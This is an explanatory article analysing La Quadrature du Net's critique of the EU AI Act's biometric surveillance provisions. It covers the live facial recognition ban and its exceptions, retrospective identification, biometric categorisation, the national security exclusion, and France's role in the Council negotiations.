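# La Quadrature du Net's critique of the biometric surveillance rules in the EU AI Act

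## What the AI Act says about cameras that analyse people

La Quadrature du Net (LQDN) is a French association, founded in 2008, that campaigns and goes to court to defend digital rights. Since 2019 it has run Technopolice, a campaign that documents the surveillance technology French cities and police forces buy, and fights its use. LQDN argues that the EU AI Act legitimises the police surveillance many people expected it to stop. Whether this criticism is fair depends a good deal on the wording of a few provisions.

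The surveillance in question is mostly algorithmic video surveillance (VSA, its French abbreviation), which is software that analyses camera footage to detect, classify or follow people, objects or behaviour. A VSA program may count a crowd, send an alert when someone falls over or climbs a fence, or find every cyclist in a day of recordings. Facial recognition has the narrower purpose of identifying a person. The software measures a face, turns the measurements into a string of numbers (a template) and compares it with templates already on file. Most VSA doesn't use stored templates or identify people by name. Both can run on the same cameras, and LQDN distrusts the distinction between them, but the strictest rules in the law depend on it.

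### From proposal to law

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed what became the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The proposal would have banned live biometric identification by police in public places, with a set of exceptions. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live identification in public by anyone, without exceptions, to ban emotion recognition by police, and to allow searches of recordings only with a judge's approval and only for serious crimes. In December 2023 Parliament's negotiators reached a deal with the national governments, which sit in the Council of the EU, that restored the exceptions. The Council adopted the Act on 21 May 2024, and the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The headline of Biometric Update's trade-press report on the final approval, *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*, is true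 only with many qualifications.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. Below them come high-risk systems, which are legal but subject to duties such as risk management, record keeping and human oversight. Some other systems carry only a duty of transparency, and the rest carry no duties under the Act. How the Act treats a program on a street camera therefore depends on its tier. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) gives the fullest official explanation of where such programs fall. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

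### Live identification by the police

Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. The Act defines nearly every term in that sentence, and much of the ban's scope depends on those definitions.

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The data can come from a person's face, gait, voice or body shape. An airport e-gate falls outside the definition because it only checks that a traveller matches her own passport. Identification counts as real-time if it happens while the camera is recording or without significant delay. The Act does not specify how long a significant delay is, but the European Commission suggests that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the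 place where they were recorded.

Publicly accessible spaces include streets, shops, stadiums and stations, whether publicly or privately owned, but not prisons or border checkpoints. Law enforcement covers the police and anyone acting on their behalf. This ban therefore does not apply to a supermarket that scans for thieves for its own purposes, which is subject to data protection law instead. The ban covers only the use of such systems, so Article 5 does not prevent a company from selling one or the police from installing cameras capable of live matching in a railway station.

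Three groups of purposes escape the ban, where the use is strictly necessary:

- finding particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and finding missing persons;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, which need only be foreseeable;
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the sixteen kinds of crime in Annex II, provided the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

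Annex II runs from terrorism, murder and rape to drug trafficking, environmental crime and sabotage.

Under Article 5(5), the police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law allowing it. That law may allow all of the exceptions or only some, and it may be stricter than the Act.

Where there is a law, the police must first assess the effect on the fundamental rights of passers-by as well as the person they are looking for, and consider whether a less intrusive method would be enough. They must also register the system in a non-public section of an EU database. Each use needs authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency, the police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. The court or authority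 must be satisfied that the use is limited to what is strictly necessary in time, area and persons, which normally rules out covering a whole city.

Even with authorisation, police may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects based only on a match, and two trained people must normally confirm the match. After each use, the police notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems. Both authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes its own yearly figures.

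Article 5(2) contains the limit that probably matters most in practice: police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". The European Commission gives the example of a busy festival. Police break the rule if they film the entrances and compare every face with a watchlist, but may comply if they have a photograph of one man wanted for drug trafficking and reason to believe he will be there. In both cases, the camera scans everyone who enters. The example makes the limit sound firmer than it is, because the Commission also accepts that police need not know whom they are looking for if they have concrete information about a planned attack at a given time and place and have built a database of the suspected group's members.

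### Searching recordings afterwards

The ban applies only to "real-time" remote identification. The Act calls identification from recordings "post" remote identification and treats it as high-risk. The preamble explains that live matching is treated differently because its results are immediate, which leaves little chance to check or correct them before police act.

Under Article 26(10), police who use retrospective identification to search for a particular suspect or convicted person need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. It may come from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision courts can review. Unlike the rules for live identification, the article does not require that authority to be independent. It also does not limit searches to a list of serious crimes.

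The Act also exempts police from needing authorisation when they first identify a potential suspect, if they rely on verifiable facts tied directly to the offence. This exemption is sizeable, since it seems to cover a detective who wants to name an unknown burglar from a still image.

Under Article 26(10), police may never use retrospective identification in an untargeted way, with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a real threat of a crime or the search for a specific missing person. They must document each use in the police file and report on their use every year. Here too, a match alone cannot justify a decision against anyone. Member states may pass stricter laws.

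### Sorting people without naming them

Some systems sort people into groups without identifying them. Article 5(1)(g) bans biometric categorisation that infers a person's race, religion or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. This ban covers sale as well as use, and it applies to private companies too. The list doesn't include age, gender or, more surprisingly, skin colour. The European Commission considers a system that claims to tell race from a voice illegal, but says the ban doesn't cover a system that sorts people by skin or eye colour.

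The same provision exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Read literally, that last phrase could free the police from the ban altogether. The European Commission seems to read it more narrowly. Its examples are officers who sort suspected child abuse images by age, eye colour or scars to identify victims, or who compare abusers' hands. The Commission does not address police who sort people in live street footage, and the Act's sentence is so badly drafted that a court could adopt either reading.

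A system that Article 5 does not ban may still be high-risk if Annex III lists it. The annex has three biometric entries: remote biometric identification, live or retrospective; categorisation by sensitive traits, where Article 5 does not ban it; and emotion recognition. Article 5 forbids emotion recognition only at work and in education, so a police camera that looks for angry faces in a crowd is high-risk but lawful under the Act. A separate heading for law enforcement includes lie detectors, tools that assess the reliability of evidence, predictions of reoffending, and the profiling of people during criminal investigations. Neither heading lists VSA as a category of its own.

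### The national security exclusion

Article 2(3) exempts from the Act any system used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. A private contractor working for an intelligence agency is therefore exempt, but police doing police work are not, even when they are guarding against threats to public security. According to the European Commission, an intelligence agency may use live facial recognition to gather intelligence without being subject to Article 5. It may use a system that is also sold for ordinary policing, although that system must comply with the Act when police use it.

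So a lot depends on what national security means. The definition in the guidelines comes from a 2020 Court of Justice judgment in a case named after LQDN. The court meant activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures, above all terrorism. Road safety does not qualify. In a second judgment the same day, the court held that a state cannot exempt itself from EU law merely by invoking national security.

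### One camera, four programs

Suppose the police in a town run four programs on a single camera above the main square.

Live facial recognition compares every passing face with a watchlist. Article 5(1)(h) prohibits this unless a national law allows it. Even with such a law, a permanent watchlist would still be illegal, because each use must concern a specific target and be limited in time and area. The European Commission rules out live matching for general security or crime prevention, and for identifying a shoplifter.

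At midnight the police start the second program, which runs the same software over the day's recordings. The people in the pictures have gone home, so this is retrospective identification, which is high-risk under Annex III and subject to Article 26(10). Officers can lawfully use it to look for the man who stabbed someone in the square at noon, and might not even need authorisation. But checking everyone who crossed the square against the whole watchlist every night looks untargeted. The police could reply that every name on the list has a link to some offence, and the text does not specify how close the link must be. The better reading is probably against them, since Article 26(10) also limits each use to what is strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence. The timing could also be disputed. If the software ran ten minutes behind the camera instead of overnight, many of the people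 would still be in the square, and the ban on live identification might well apply.

The third program, which follows a man by his red jacket, is the hardest to classify. Clothes are not biometric data, and the European Commission states that sorting people by clothes or accessories, even by a scarf or a cross, is not biometric categorisation. A program that used only the jacket would fall outside Article 5 and the biometric entries in Annex III. But tracking software can also use build, posture and gait, which the Act's preamble lists among the features used to identify people. For a program that uses these features, it matters whether following somebody counts as identifying him.

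The guidelines can be read two ways on this point. The Commission writes that following a suspect to see where he escapes can count as biometric identification, because one of the exceptions in Article 5 refers to "localisation". It also writes that identification is impossible without a reference database, which a program tracking an unknown man would seem to lack. One of its examples, gait recognition that checks video against "previously captured templates", may reconcile the two statements. On that view, a template of the man made a minute earlier could serve as the database, and Article 5 would ban the program unless an exception applied. If such a template does not count as a database, the program might still be high-risk as profiling, since EU data protection law for the police treats automated analysis of a person's movements as profiling when it is used to evaluate him. Or the Act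 might not regulate the program at all.

The fourth program sends an alert when a bag has stood alone for two minutes. It looks for an object, compares nobody with a database, and matches no entry in Article 5 or Annex III. The nearest official statement is in the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the two lists. In it, the Commission concluded that cameras that detect traffic offences or track crowd density pose less risk than the police uses in Annex III, in part because they protect safety "without direct effect on fundamental rights". The Commission did not discuss bags, but the same reasoning fits them. This answer is provisional, because when the review came out in May 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. If an operator uses the software to trace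 the bag's owner back through the footage, all the doubts about following people apply here too.

### What changed in 2026

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), generally called the digital omnibus, which moved the start to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

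Article 26(10) belongs to the delayed part of the Act, so police are not yet bound by its authorisation rule for retrospective identification or its prohibition on untargeted searches. Until December 2027, the overnight search in the square is governed by national law and the EU's data protection directive for police, which allows biometric processing only where strictly necessary.

A system in service before the new date has to meet the duties only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Union also clarified that this grace period applies to the model, so if a single unit was lawfully placed on the market before the deadline, suppliers can keep selling identical ones on the old terms.

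The omnibus left the biometric bans unchanged. It amended Article 5 only to add bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. When the European Commission consulted member states in 2025, most of those present saw no need to change the list of banned practices, largely because they had too little experience with it to judge. The rules for enforcing the bans began to apply only on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the bans themselves.

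## Why LQDN says the Act permits what it claims to ban

LQDN has made its case against the AI Act twice. La Quadrature du Net's *AI Regulation* was a reply to the Commission's draft in 2021. La Quadrature du Net's *With the AI Act adopted, the techno-solutionist gold-rush can continue* appeared on 22 May 2024, the day after the Council adopted the final text. Three years of negotiation lay between them, but LQDN's argument hardly moved. In 2024 it objected to some provisions that were new, such as the national security exclusion, and it dropped an old complaint that citizens had no means of redress. (The final Act lets anyone complain to the market surveillance authority.)

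### Exceptions as permission

In 2021 LQDN wrote that the draft's exceptions were so broad that the ban was "actually an authorisation". The claim makes more sense given that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public, as European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups and an ally of LQDN, noted in *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024). A law that forbids it except to find kidnap victims, stop terrorist attacks and catch certain suspects gives governments their first model of a lawful system, which EDRi called a "blueprint". LQDN added that the security industry and its political allies had used the same examples, missing children and terrorism, for years.

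The EU's data protection authorities also warned, in a joint opinion of June 2021, that the draft's exceptions could leave the ban meaningless in practice. LQDN cites the opinion in *S'opposer à la vidéosurveillance automatisée* (2022).

LQDN also expects the exceptions to grow, and in 2024 called them "feet in the door". They have not grown at EU level so far, though two years is a short time in which to judge the prediction. Adding a crime to Annex II requires a new EU law, and when the EU reopened Article 5 in the 2026 omnibus, it left the exceptions unchanged.

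### Live and recorded

In 2021, LQDN asked "what difference is there" between mass facial recognition applied immediately and the same thing done a few hours later. LQDN's explanation for the distinction was political: it reassured police forces, above all the French, who were already using faces from recordings to search their files.

LQDN told French members of parliament in a dossier, Technopolice's *Projet de loi relatif aux Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023), that VSA software uses the same settings whether it flags a "suspicious" event as it happens or finds it in the archive the next day. Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas suggest in Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) that retrospective identification may do more harm than live identification, because it draws on more footage and allows more time to process it. Someone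 who fears that police could identify her months after a demonstration may decide not to attend.

The Act's preamble's reason, that live results leave little time to catch mistakes, does not answer this objection, because the person at the demonstration has most to fear from a correct match.

LQDN is less convincing when it writes that any use escapes the ban once it is no longer in real time. That is true of Article 5, but LQDN leaves out Article 26(10), which forbids police to search recordings in an untargeted way. The final Act therefore does prohibit, on paper, the mass search that LQDN asked about in 2021, though LQDN can reply that this rule won't bind anyone until December 2027.

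### High-risk means allowed

In 2021 LQDN listed technologies that the Commission had classed as high-risk instead of banning, among them lie detection, emotion analysis and predictive policing, and concluded that the draft "authorised [them] in principle". In 2024 it found that nearly everything Technopolice campaigns against seemed lawful, and at most high-risk. LQDN doubts that the duties attached to high-risk systems ever stop a project. It gives the example of Nice, where the mayor's office sent its impact assessment to CNIL, the French data protection authority, only a few days before a facial recognition trial.

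LQDN's main charge is that companies check themselves. This is correct for most of Annex III, including the heading for law enforcement, where the manufacturer carries out its own conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the Act's requirements. Biometric systems have stricter rules, and EDRi even writes in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) that they must undergo third-party testing. But Article 43 lets a manufacturer of biometric systems choose self-assessment if it has fully applied the official technical standards, and LQDN says industry can do as it likes in the bodies that write those standards. When a police system does get an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority carries it out, not one of the private certification firms that LQDN describes.

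LQDN also criticises the filter in Article 6(3). A system on the Annex III list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task" or prepares work that a human will do. The company decides whether its product qualifies. It has to document its reasons and register the system, but EDRi points out that nobody systematically checks its assessment. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) quotes an internal paper in which the European Parliament's legal service objected to the "high level of subjectivity left to companies".

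LQDN doesn't mention that a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. A company therefore can't use the filter for software that evaluates how someone behaves or moves. Plain face matching may not amount to profiling, but a company would struggle to present a search for one face among thousands as a narrow procedural task. The filter is a weakness in the Act, but it matters less for police cameras than LQDN suggests.

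LQDN is right about the register. The closed section for police systems holds less information than the public database for other high-risk systems, and Giannini and Tas explain that only the Commission and national supervisors can read it. The public won't see the impact assessments either, which is a serious problem for LQDN because it depends on documents to find out what cities have bought.

### From necessity to risk

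These complaints reflect LQDN's view, stated in 2024, that the Act aims "above all" to make AI socially acceptable so that governments and companies can deploy it more easily. This claim about motives is hard to prove, and LQDN cites no document in which the drafters state such an aim. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) lists the Act's official aims as promoting innovation and ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

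LQDN didn't invent the vocabulary, however. Tréguer recalls in *In France, the eternal return of facial recognition* that in 2019 French gendarmerie headquarters invited him and another LQDN member to discuss the "social acceptability of facial recognition" with police officials, scientists and industrialists. A colonel there presented a memo arguing that the technology could end the controversy over racial profiling, because identity checks would be permanent and universal. The episode shows how some French officials thought about public opinion, but not why the Commission wrote the Act as it did.

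LQDN made a better version of the argument, one that doesn't depend on anyone's motives, in its 2022 reply to a CNIL consultation on VSA. Under EU data protection law, police may process biometric data only where this is strictly necessary. The processing is presumed unlawful unless the police show that no less intrusive method would work. Under a law that sorts technologies by risk, however, a system is lawful unless it appears dangerous enough to restrict, and in practice the people under surveillance have to demonstrate the danger. LQDN argues that they will usually fail, because the harm that mass surveillance does to a society is diffuse, while the police can always point to a recent crime.

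LQDN gives the example of a legislator who compares facial recognition of everyone in a public space with facial recognition of only some of them. The second looks less risky, so a risk-based law might ban the first and allow the second. LQDN objects that nobody has asked whether either is necessary, and that low risk does not make a technology necessary.

The obvious reply to LQDN is that the AI Act adds to data protection law and does not replace it. EDRi stresses that whatever was illegal under the older rules remains illegal, and that no data protection authority in the EU has expressly allowed police to use live identification. The reply seems right for most VSA, where the strict necessity test still applies. It is less clear for live identification, because the preamble describes Article 5(1)(h) as a special rule that takes precedence over the data protection directive's article on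 biometric data. Giannini and Tas fear that this could let police get around limits that exist today because many countries never passed a specific law on biometric processing, though they think new national legislation could fix this. LQDN noticed the same clause in the 2021 draft.

### Whether VSA is biometric

The strict necessity test applies only to biometric data, so it matters a great deal to LQDN that VSA count as biometric even when it identifies nobody.

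EU data protection law defines biometric data as data that result from specific technical processing, relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. VSA easily meets the first condition, and often the second, since it analyses bodies, gait and gestures. The dispute is about whether the data it produces allow or confirm unique identification.

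LQDN argues that identifying a person uniquely means singling them out, with or without a name. The Paris transport operator RATP, for example, has tested software that flags people who stand still for more than 300 seconds. To do this, the software must match a figure in one image to the same figure in an image from five minutes earlier. LQDN says it therefore gives each person a kind of fingerprint made up of body, clothes and posture. It then draws a box round the flagged person on an operator's screen, and an officer goes to find them. The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's data protection authorities sit, gives some support to LQDN's reading. It regards a shopping centre that detects particular visitors by their physical features and follows them as carrying out biometric identification, even though the centre doesn't know who they are.

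The French government took the opposite view when it legalised some VSA for the 2024 Olympics. Its bill stated that the software processed no biometric data and only signalled certain predefined events. The sports minister told parliament that the government did not want a biometric identification system, "either now or in the future". The strongest argument for this position is that software can measure the density of a crowd or detect smoke without distinguishing one person from another.

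In *France becomes the first European country to legalize biometric surveillance*, LQDN called this "the lie of biometrics". A French statute certainly can't change the meaning of a term in EU law, but that doesn't settle whether a given program meets the definition. LQDN's argument is strong for software that follows a person from camera to camera, plausible for software that detects loitering, and weak for software that measures crowd density or spots abandoned bags. LQDN tries to cover the weaker cases by saying that every alert ends with an officer identifying someone. That reasoning would also cover ordinary video surveillance, where an officer may identify someone after a tip from a colleague watching a screen. The definition depends on what the processing produces, not on what people do next.

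If a program is biometric in this sense, police need a specific legal basis and must prove strict necessity, which LQDN thinks they could almost never do. If it isn't, they only have to meet the ordinary, looser requirement of proportionality.

Winning this argument would gain LQDN much less under the AI Act. The Act's definition of biometric data is broader and doesn't require unique identification. The Council had proposed this by December 2022, which LQDN noted with approval in its dossier. But the Act doesn't ban a program just for being biometric. A loitering alert could count as biometric without matching anyone against a reference database or inferring a sensitive trait.

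LQDN's 2024 remark that Article 5(2) "seems to cover" many uses of VSA is hard to accept, because Article 5(2) sets conditions for live identification where an exception allows it and doesn't extend the ban to other software. At most, LQDN's reading could work for programs that follow a person by build or gait. But this correction strengthens LQDN's case, since if Article 5 never covered most VSA, the Act restricts it even less than LQDN wrote.

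### Sorting people by race or belief

In 2024, LQDN claimed that an exception in Article 5(1)(g) lets police use computer vision to infer people's race, political opinions or sexual orientation. Tréguer repeated the claim in 2025, and Maggiore and colleagues read the provision in much the same way.

The words about inferring race and opinions come from the ban itself, though LQDN quotes them as if they described what police may do. The exception is the badly drafted clause on labelling datasets and categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The Act's preamble, reproduced in the consultancy DATUREX's *Recital 30*, gives sorting images by hair or eye colour as an example. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise describes an exemption for datasets. On this reading, officers may search a collection of photographs for red-haired men, but may not use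 a program to pick out those who look Muslim.

LQDN could answer that a preamble can't narrow an article whose wording is open, and that France asked during the negotiations to keep the option of searching for people by religious or political badges. LQDN's reading is therefore possible, but it presented the worst reading of an ambiguous clause as the plain meaning of the law.

### An exception is not a legal basis

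Neither of LQDN's two texts mentions that live identification requires a national law and authorisation for each use, which is their largest omission. LQDN wrote in 2024 that real-time facial recognition "will be possible" for the listed purposes. Giannini and Tas, who are otherwise critical of the Act, conclude that states can use the exceptions only through national law.

The Dutch digital rights lawyer Anton Ekker, who is very critical of governments' use of algorithms, told Maggiore and colleagues it was "not correct" to conclude that things are allowed because there are exceptions. National constitutions still protect fundamental rights, and he expects the exemptions to have little effect in practice.

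This reply is legally correct if "authorisation" is taken literally, because the Act itself gives no police officer the power to use live facial recognition. In a country without an authorising law, the Act makes such use clearly illegal, whereas the older directive left its legality open to argument.

LQDN can still defend the word in a political sense. A government that wants a national law and has the votes can pass one without much difficulty, and ministers can now present their bill as an application of European rules. LQDN's experience in court also gives it an answer to Ekker's faith in constitutional safeguards. It reported in its 2022 text that, after some ten years of litigation, it had usually stopped unlawful practices only after police had deployed them, sometimes on a large scale. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, made a similar objection in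 the same investigation by Maggiore and colleagues. She said that oversight mostly starts after the violation, and that the people affected often lack the means to complain or the trust that anyone will listen.

### Where LQDN and EDRi part

EDRi agrees with much of this. It calls the bans "full of holes" and says that the Act legitimises practices that can never be compatible with fundamental rights. But it also sees the Act as something to build on, because the Act reflects the principle that a democratic society must prohibit some AI systems outright. Industry and conservative lawmakers had resisted that principle, and EDRi hopes that other parts of the world will adopt it.

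EDRi's guide urges campaigners to press for full national bans, which Article 5(5) permits, and supplies draft wording. In April 2025 Martin, Panot and other French deputies tabled such a bill, the *Proposition de loi visant à l'interdiction de la reconnaissance faciale*. If a government insists on authorising live identification, EDRi suggests narrowing the law by adopting one exception instead of three, raising the threshold from four years in prison to six, removing crimes such as sabotage from the list, deleting the emergency procedure, and letting only judges approve a use. It argues that with enough conditions, police would almost never be able to use the system.

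It also proposes going to court over the meaning of single words. EDRi, following the law professor Douwe Korff, takes "confirm" in Article 5(2) to mean that police must already know who the targeted person is. The Commission's later guidelines are more permissive, so a court would have to decide. Elsewhere, EDRi is too optimistic when it says that police may not search recordings until their country has passed a law that meets the Act's conditions, because Article 26(10) contains no such requirement.

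In *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026), LQDN rejects any improvement of the legal framework and demands an outright ban. It published the text on 2 November, after the justice minister had announced that facial recognition would help identify protesters, but the text had first appeared in March in the brochure *Reconnaissance faciale et contrôle d'identité*. LQDN bases its argument on French history. In 1883 Alphonse Bertillon, who worked for the Paris police, devised a system for identifying people by their bodily measurements. When the Vichy regime took power in 1940, methods of this kind were ready for use against Jews, communists and members of the Resistance. Better authorisation rules would not answer this argument, because a government that inherits the equipment can also rewrite the rules. It could repeal a ban too, but it would then have to install the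 equipment first. The AI Act's ban does little to create that obstacle, because it leaves police free to install the equipment.

The two groups are closer in practice than this suggests. LQDN also goes to court, mostly with data protection law, and EDRi would prefer a total ban to any of its fallbacks. They disagree about what to do when they can't get a total ban. EDRi would work on the details of a bad law, though it admits that campaigning in up to 27 countries may be harder than it was in Brussels. LQDN objects that even strict rules still authorise the surveillance. Their circumstances may explain part of the difference. EDRi sees the best chance of national bans in Germany and Austria, whose representatives were the most outspoken about live identification during the negotiations. LQDN works in a country where the justice minister announced in 2025 that he wanted to legalise it.

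## What France sought in the Council

La Quadrature du Net (LQDN) blames France more than any other government. In May 2024 it wrote that France bore a "historic responsibility" for the gap between the Commission's early promises and the final Act, and that, "with the complicity of other EU players", France had left the police and the surveillance industry a free hand. LQDN gave almost no detail about how France did this, since governments negotiate EU laws largely behind closed doors.

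Eight months later, on 22 January 2025, Maggiore and colleagues published more evidence in an investigation for Investigate Europe, a cross-border journalism organisation, with the French outlet Disclose among its partners. They analysed more than 100 documents from meetings of Coreper, the committee where the ambassadors of the 27 member states prepare the Council's decisions, and spoke to people who attended the negotiations. The French government did not respond to their questions. Council papers and a leaked negotiating text make it possible to check how far French requests ended up in the law.

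### National security

According to the minutes of a meeting on 18 November 2022, France's representative told the ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". The ambassadors were settling the Council's opening position for its talks with the European Parliament. Maggiore and colleagues explain that France wanted the exemption to cover any authority acting for national security, not only the military. Eight states backed the French position at a later meeting: Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden.

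As the word "maintained" indicates, France was defending an exclusion already in the draft. The presidency of the Council, which chairs meetings and writes the compromise texts, passes to a different country every six months. Slovenia added the national security exclusion when it held the presidency in late 2021, according to its progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The same draft widened the purposes for which police could use live identification. France held the presidency next and published its own compromise texts, which EDRi's *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights* mentions, but the French interventions that Maggiore and colleagues quote all come from later meetings.

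The leaked minutes are also the only source for what France said that day. The official account of the meeting, the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2022), does not mention France. It notes that the ambassadors "prepared" the item and attaches a statement in which Germany supports the text but asks for improvements.

A year later the exclusion was nearly narrowed. In October 2023 Spain, which now held the presidency, sent ambassadors a note with possible compromises, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). One option was to state only that the Act did not affect the states' responsibility for defence and national security, "in line with EU law". Another kept the full exemption for defence but used looser wording for national security. The Council used the second option in the text it put to Parliament in the final negotiations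 in December. Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* published that text on the German news site netzpolitik.org. It excluded systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes, but on national security it only preserved the states' competences.

The final Article 2(3) also excludes systems used exclusively for national security. Someone restored the stronger wording between December and the final law, but none of the published documents shows who. This exclusion is the part of the result closest to what France had asked for. A source in the European Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle was "one of the toughest and we lost it".

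France may have wanted a broader exclusion than it got. In *Directive européenne sur l'intelligence artificielle*, a question put to the government on 29 January 2025, the left-wing deputy Ugo Bernalicis cited a Disclose source who said that only France had asked to exclude public order policing completely. That would explain how France could have eight allies on national security but none on public order policing. If the source is right, France failed to get this exclusion, at least under the European Commission's interpretation, in which the Act still covers ordinary police work. Maggiore and colleagues overstate the national security exclusion when they write that police with national security concerns could now freely target climate demonstrations.

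### The warning about companies

On 15 November 2023 the French delegation warned the other ambassadors that if the Act did not permit wider use of the technologies, companies might move to "regions where fundamental rights did not play a role". Maggiore and colleagues name no state that backed this warning. They connect the warning with France's concern for its AI companies, notably Mistral AI, which develops language models.

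It is hard to link the warning to a specific article of the Act. Maggiore and colleagues mention it alongside the filter that lets companies decide that a listed system is not high-risk, but according to the Spanish note, negotiators were already arguing over how to classify high-risk systems at the start of October. The warning was also a weak argument about live facial recognition, because the Act does not stop French companies from developing and selling it. The argument is stronger for biometric categorisation, where the Act bans sale as well as use.

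### Searching for signs of belief

The French government made its most controversial request in a document it sent to the Council on 24 November 2023. It wrote that it was "very important" to keep the possibility of searching for a person who expresses a religious belief or political opinion, for instance by wearing a badge, but only if that person "is involved in violent extremism or presents a terrorist risk". Bernalicis left out this condition when he quoted the document in the National Assembly, which made the request sound much broader.

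This exception, too, predated France's request. Five weeks earlier, the Spanish note had called biometric categorisation "an important tool for law enforcement authorities" and suggested letting police sort people by political opinion, religion or sexual orientation where the characteristic had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. In December the Council asked Parliament for an exception of this kind, extended to race and union membership. France's version was narrower because it required a link to extremism or terrorism, while the Council's covered any specific crime.

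Parliament wanted a ban without an exception for police, and Henning at first thought it had won. The final Article 5(1)(g) has no exception for traits linked to a crime, but it does have the badly drafted clause on labelling datasets and categorising biometric data in law enforcement. That clause may give police much less than France wanted or, on LQDN's reading, much more.

The example of the badge has since lost most of its importance, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines do not treat sorting people by clothes or accessories as biometric categorisation. Software that looks only for a badge therefore falls outside the ban. French officials could not have known this in 2023, and they reasonably worried that a ban would stop police from looking for a suspect they knew only by the emblem of a violent group. The condition in the French letter limits whom the police may look for,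 but software that searches for an emblem picks out everyone who wears it, including people who have nothing to do with violence.

### The list of offences

At a meeting of EU ambassadors (Coreper) in late November 2023, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pushed for a longer list of crimes for which police could use live identification to find suspects. Greece agreed and also demanded that any ban not cover prisons and border zones.

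They did not get the list of offences they wanted. The Commission's 2021 draft covered the 32 categories of offence for which police can use a European arrest warrant. The Council's December text had 19, and the final Annex II has 16. It omits computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. Greece had more success with its own demand, since the Act's definition of publicly accessible spaces excludes prisons and border checkpoints.

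### The government's defence

Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for Europe and foreign affairs, answered Bernalicis in the National Assembly a week after the investigation appeared. He did not deny that France had asked for exemptions. He said France had opposed parts of the Act because they would have made France and Europe depend for years on American and Chinese tools, and because national security belongs to the member states. He argued that those who build a technology always have more influence over its use than those who regulate it. He called France, which systematically asks for such exemptions, a lookout that reminds the Commission of its limits.

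The national security argument has a solid legal basis. The Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and Slovenia relied on the same principle in 2021. If the EU has no power to regulate a matter, excluding it from the Act removes no protection the EU could have given. It is harder to say where national security ends. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Maggiore and colleagues that under Court of Justice rulings, private companies that help with national security remain subject to EU law, and a state must justify any exception. Article 2(3), however, exempts contractors as well as the state.

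Barrot's argument doesn't apply to the other requests, the letter about badges and the list of offences, because they concerned police work, which the EU can regulate. The government's case for these, made in the letter, is that police need the tools against terrorists and violent extremists. Barrot did not discuss the letter. When Bernalicis concluded that the government wanted to leave the state free to keep files on people's ethnicity, religion or politics, the minister called out "No!"

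LQDN had already dismissed the argument about technological independence as "entirely misleading". It pointed out that Mistral AI announced a partnership with Microsoft as soon as negotiators had agreed on the Act. The partnership is awkward for a government that presented Mistral as a national champion, but it does little to show whether French police would have had to buy their camera software abroad.

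Bernalicis also accused ministers of lying, because they had assured parliament in 2023 that they did not want biometric recognition. The government could fairly reply that keeping an option open in EU law is different from planning to use it. But the assurance had also covered the future, and the government had little reason to ask for a longer list of crimes if it had no interest in live identification.

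In May 2025 he tried again with written question 6750, *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique et logiciels de reconnaissance faciale*. This time he asked which companies the government had consulted when it prepared its position on the Act, and what part they had played. In July 2025 the National Assembly's page for the question still showed no answer.

### What French parliamentarians wanted

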